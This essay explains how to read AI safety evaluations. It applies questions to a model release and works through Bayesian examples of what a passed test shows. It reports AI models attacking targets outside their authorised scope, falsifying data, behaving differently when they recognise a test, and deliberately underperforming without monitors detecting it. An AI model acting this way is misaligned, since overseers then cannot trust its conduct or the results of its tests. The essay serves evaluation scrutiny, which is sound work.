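7. What did the testers leave unresolved? Anthropic's tools found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 had recognised a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how this changed the model's behaviour.

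8. Who could have said no? The best answer names a person or body with the power to delay the release, and gives an example of when they used it.

### Applying the questions to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results from a test based on the July incident in which the company's models attacked other organisations. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while Astra did so in 0%.

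The test uses hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI chose some of the hardest exercises and hid a second copy of the flag in a honeypot, an easier target outside the assignment. A model that kept failing at the real problem could cheat by attacking the honeypot.

The system card gives Sol's failure rate as 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort, compared with 48% in the announcement, possibly because the settings differed. A slightly updated version of the test gave 59.6%. Sol did badly on every version, and Astra made no attempt on any of them. In its description, OpenAI does not identify the snapshot of Astra but says the test ran without the safeguards against hacking, so the result applies to the model itself, not the more protected product that customers use.

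OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, in the roughly two months between the incident and the release. OpenAI tried hard to get the model to cheat, and Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, which created a strong incentive to do so. OpenAI did not build training exercises to match this test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks.

The description includes no error rate for the grader. When OpenAI later repeated the test and gave the model more time, the grader flagged one run as an attack, and staff cleared it after reading it. Reading that run could not reveal attacks the grader had missed, but there were probably few, because in a separate experiment a monitor with access to everything the models did caught every successful attack on a honeypot. Such an attack is much easier to recognise than subtly bad medical advice.

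OpenAI states no pass mark for the test, but this matters little when the result is zero. The number of runs matters more, and OpenAI omits it from the written description. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test, which implies at least 400 runs. If those runs were independent, Astra's true attack rate is probably below about 0.75%. But OpenAI planted only two kinds of honeypot, and Astra might treat a third differently. OpenAI also doesn't say in the description whether staff used the test to choose between versions of the model.

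The most serious doubts come from outside testers, whose findings OpenAI printed in the same card. The UK AI Security Institute built simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. In 60 of 499 attempts (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, such as by submitting malicious code to an open-source project. The institute had not told Astra whether the internet was off limits. When it ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute did not yet know how much this affected its actions.

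Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Neither group could stop the release, which was up to OpenAI's leaders. The alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass determined only whether OpenAI could use it internally.

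A reader can reasonably accept that Astra is much less likely than Sol to attack a honeypot in this kind of exercise. The evidence for a broader claim is considerably weaker. In the card's overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". That comparison may be true, but the institute's tests suggest that Astra still leaves its scope fairly often when the limits are unclear. OpenAI does not mention those tests in the overview, so someone who read only the first few pages would miss the most important qualification.

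### How much a pass should reassure

The value of a pass depends on how often safe and unsafe models pass the test. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe, and that safe models pass a test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are unsafe and 20 of those pass. The other 900 are safe and 855 of them pass. The chance that a model is unsafe after passing is

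20 ÷ (20 + 855) = 2.3%.

This is a large improvement on 10%, but the table shows how quickly the improvement shrinks if the developer repeats the test after a failure, or if some unsafe models recognise the test and behave well during it.

| How the model passed | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passing model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 20% | 95% | 2.3% |
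| One repeat allowed after a failure | 36% | 99.75% | 3.9% |
| Two repeats allowed after failures | 48.8% | 99.99% | 5.1% |
| One run, half of unsafe models recognise the test | 60% | 95% | 6.6% |
| Two repeats allowed, half of unsafe models recognise the test | 74.4% | 99.99% | 7.6% |

In the last row, the pass barely changes the reader's original estimate of 10%. A card that mentions neither repeats nor the model's awareness of tests could read the same in all five situations.

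A second test helps a lot if its weaknesses differ from the first test's. If a model passes two independent tests, each as good as the original, the chance that it is unsafe falls to 0.5%. But if half of unsafe models recognise both tests, passing the second lowers the chance only from 6.6% to 6.0%. Two tests that work in different ways may therefore be more reassuring than ten that a model can recognise.

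The answer also depends on the reader's initial estimate of the risk. A single clean pass should lower a 1% estimate to 0.2% and a 30% estimate to 8.3%. So a company and its critics can agree about every detail of a test and still disagree about whether to release the model.

A failure changes the estimate more than a pass does. With the original figures, 80 of the 100 unsafe models fail and so do 45 of the 900 safe ones, so a failing model has a 64% chance of being unsafe. If a model passes one such test and fails another, the chance is 27%, well above the starting 10%. Astra's record is a little like this, with a clean result on OpenAI's test and a worrying one on the institute's, although nobody knows the true pass rates for either test. Averaging the two results, or counting them as one point each, would make the model look safer than the evidence justifies.

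### When to believe a reported danger

A report that a model is dangerous is usually more credible than a report that it is not. One verified success proves that a model can do something, whereas a claim that it cannot depends on how well the testers searched. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

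A developer has little reason to invent a danger, because reporting one may force it to add safeguards or delay a launch. Several common faults in testing, such as poor elicitation and a model that recognises the test, tend to hide dangers.

There are exceptions, because some dangerous abilities are also selling points. In its launch announcement, OpenAI listed Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench among the model's achievements. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warned in the system card that Astra's training data might have included information about these older flaws, which would inflate the results. On a version with flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, Astra scored 31.5%. This is still far above the smaller GPT-6 Sol's 5.5%, so the danger is real, but the 100% figure exaggerates it.

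A company can also find more dangers by spending more on the search. Ho (2026) raised this possibility in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. If a laboratory spends ten times as much looking for security flaws with a new model as it did with the old one, the larger budget may explain why it found some of the additional flaws. A fair comparison would give both models the same budget.

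Some tests are designed to raise many false alarms. Suppose that unsafe models pass a strict test 1% of the time and safe ones pass 60% of the time. With the same starting estimate of 10%, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe to 0.2%, while a failure raises it only to 22%. A clean result from this test is therefore more informative than an alarming one. A precautionary classification, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex, is also weaker evidence of danger than a finding such as a demonstrated attack.

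A claim that a model lacks an ability is most convincing when testers removed its safeguards, tried hard and still saw it fall well short of a published threshold. In one of its tests for the most serious biological risks, on how coronaviruses enter cells, OpenAI set the threshold at 0.75 and reported a score of 0.45 for Astra. That score came from a helpful-only version, because OpenAI reported whichever result was closest to the threshold. The margin was much narrower on another test, on predicting how well modified viruses assemble, where Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI also found that when researchers told Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra held back on the biology tests, but it makes a narrow margin below a threshold less reassuring than it would have been for an earlier model.
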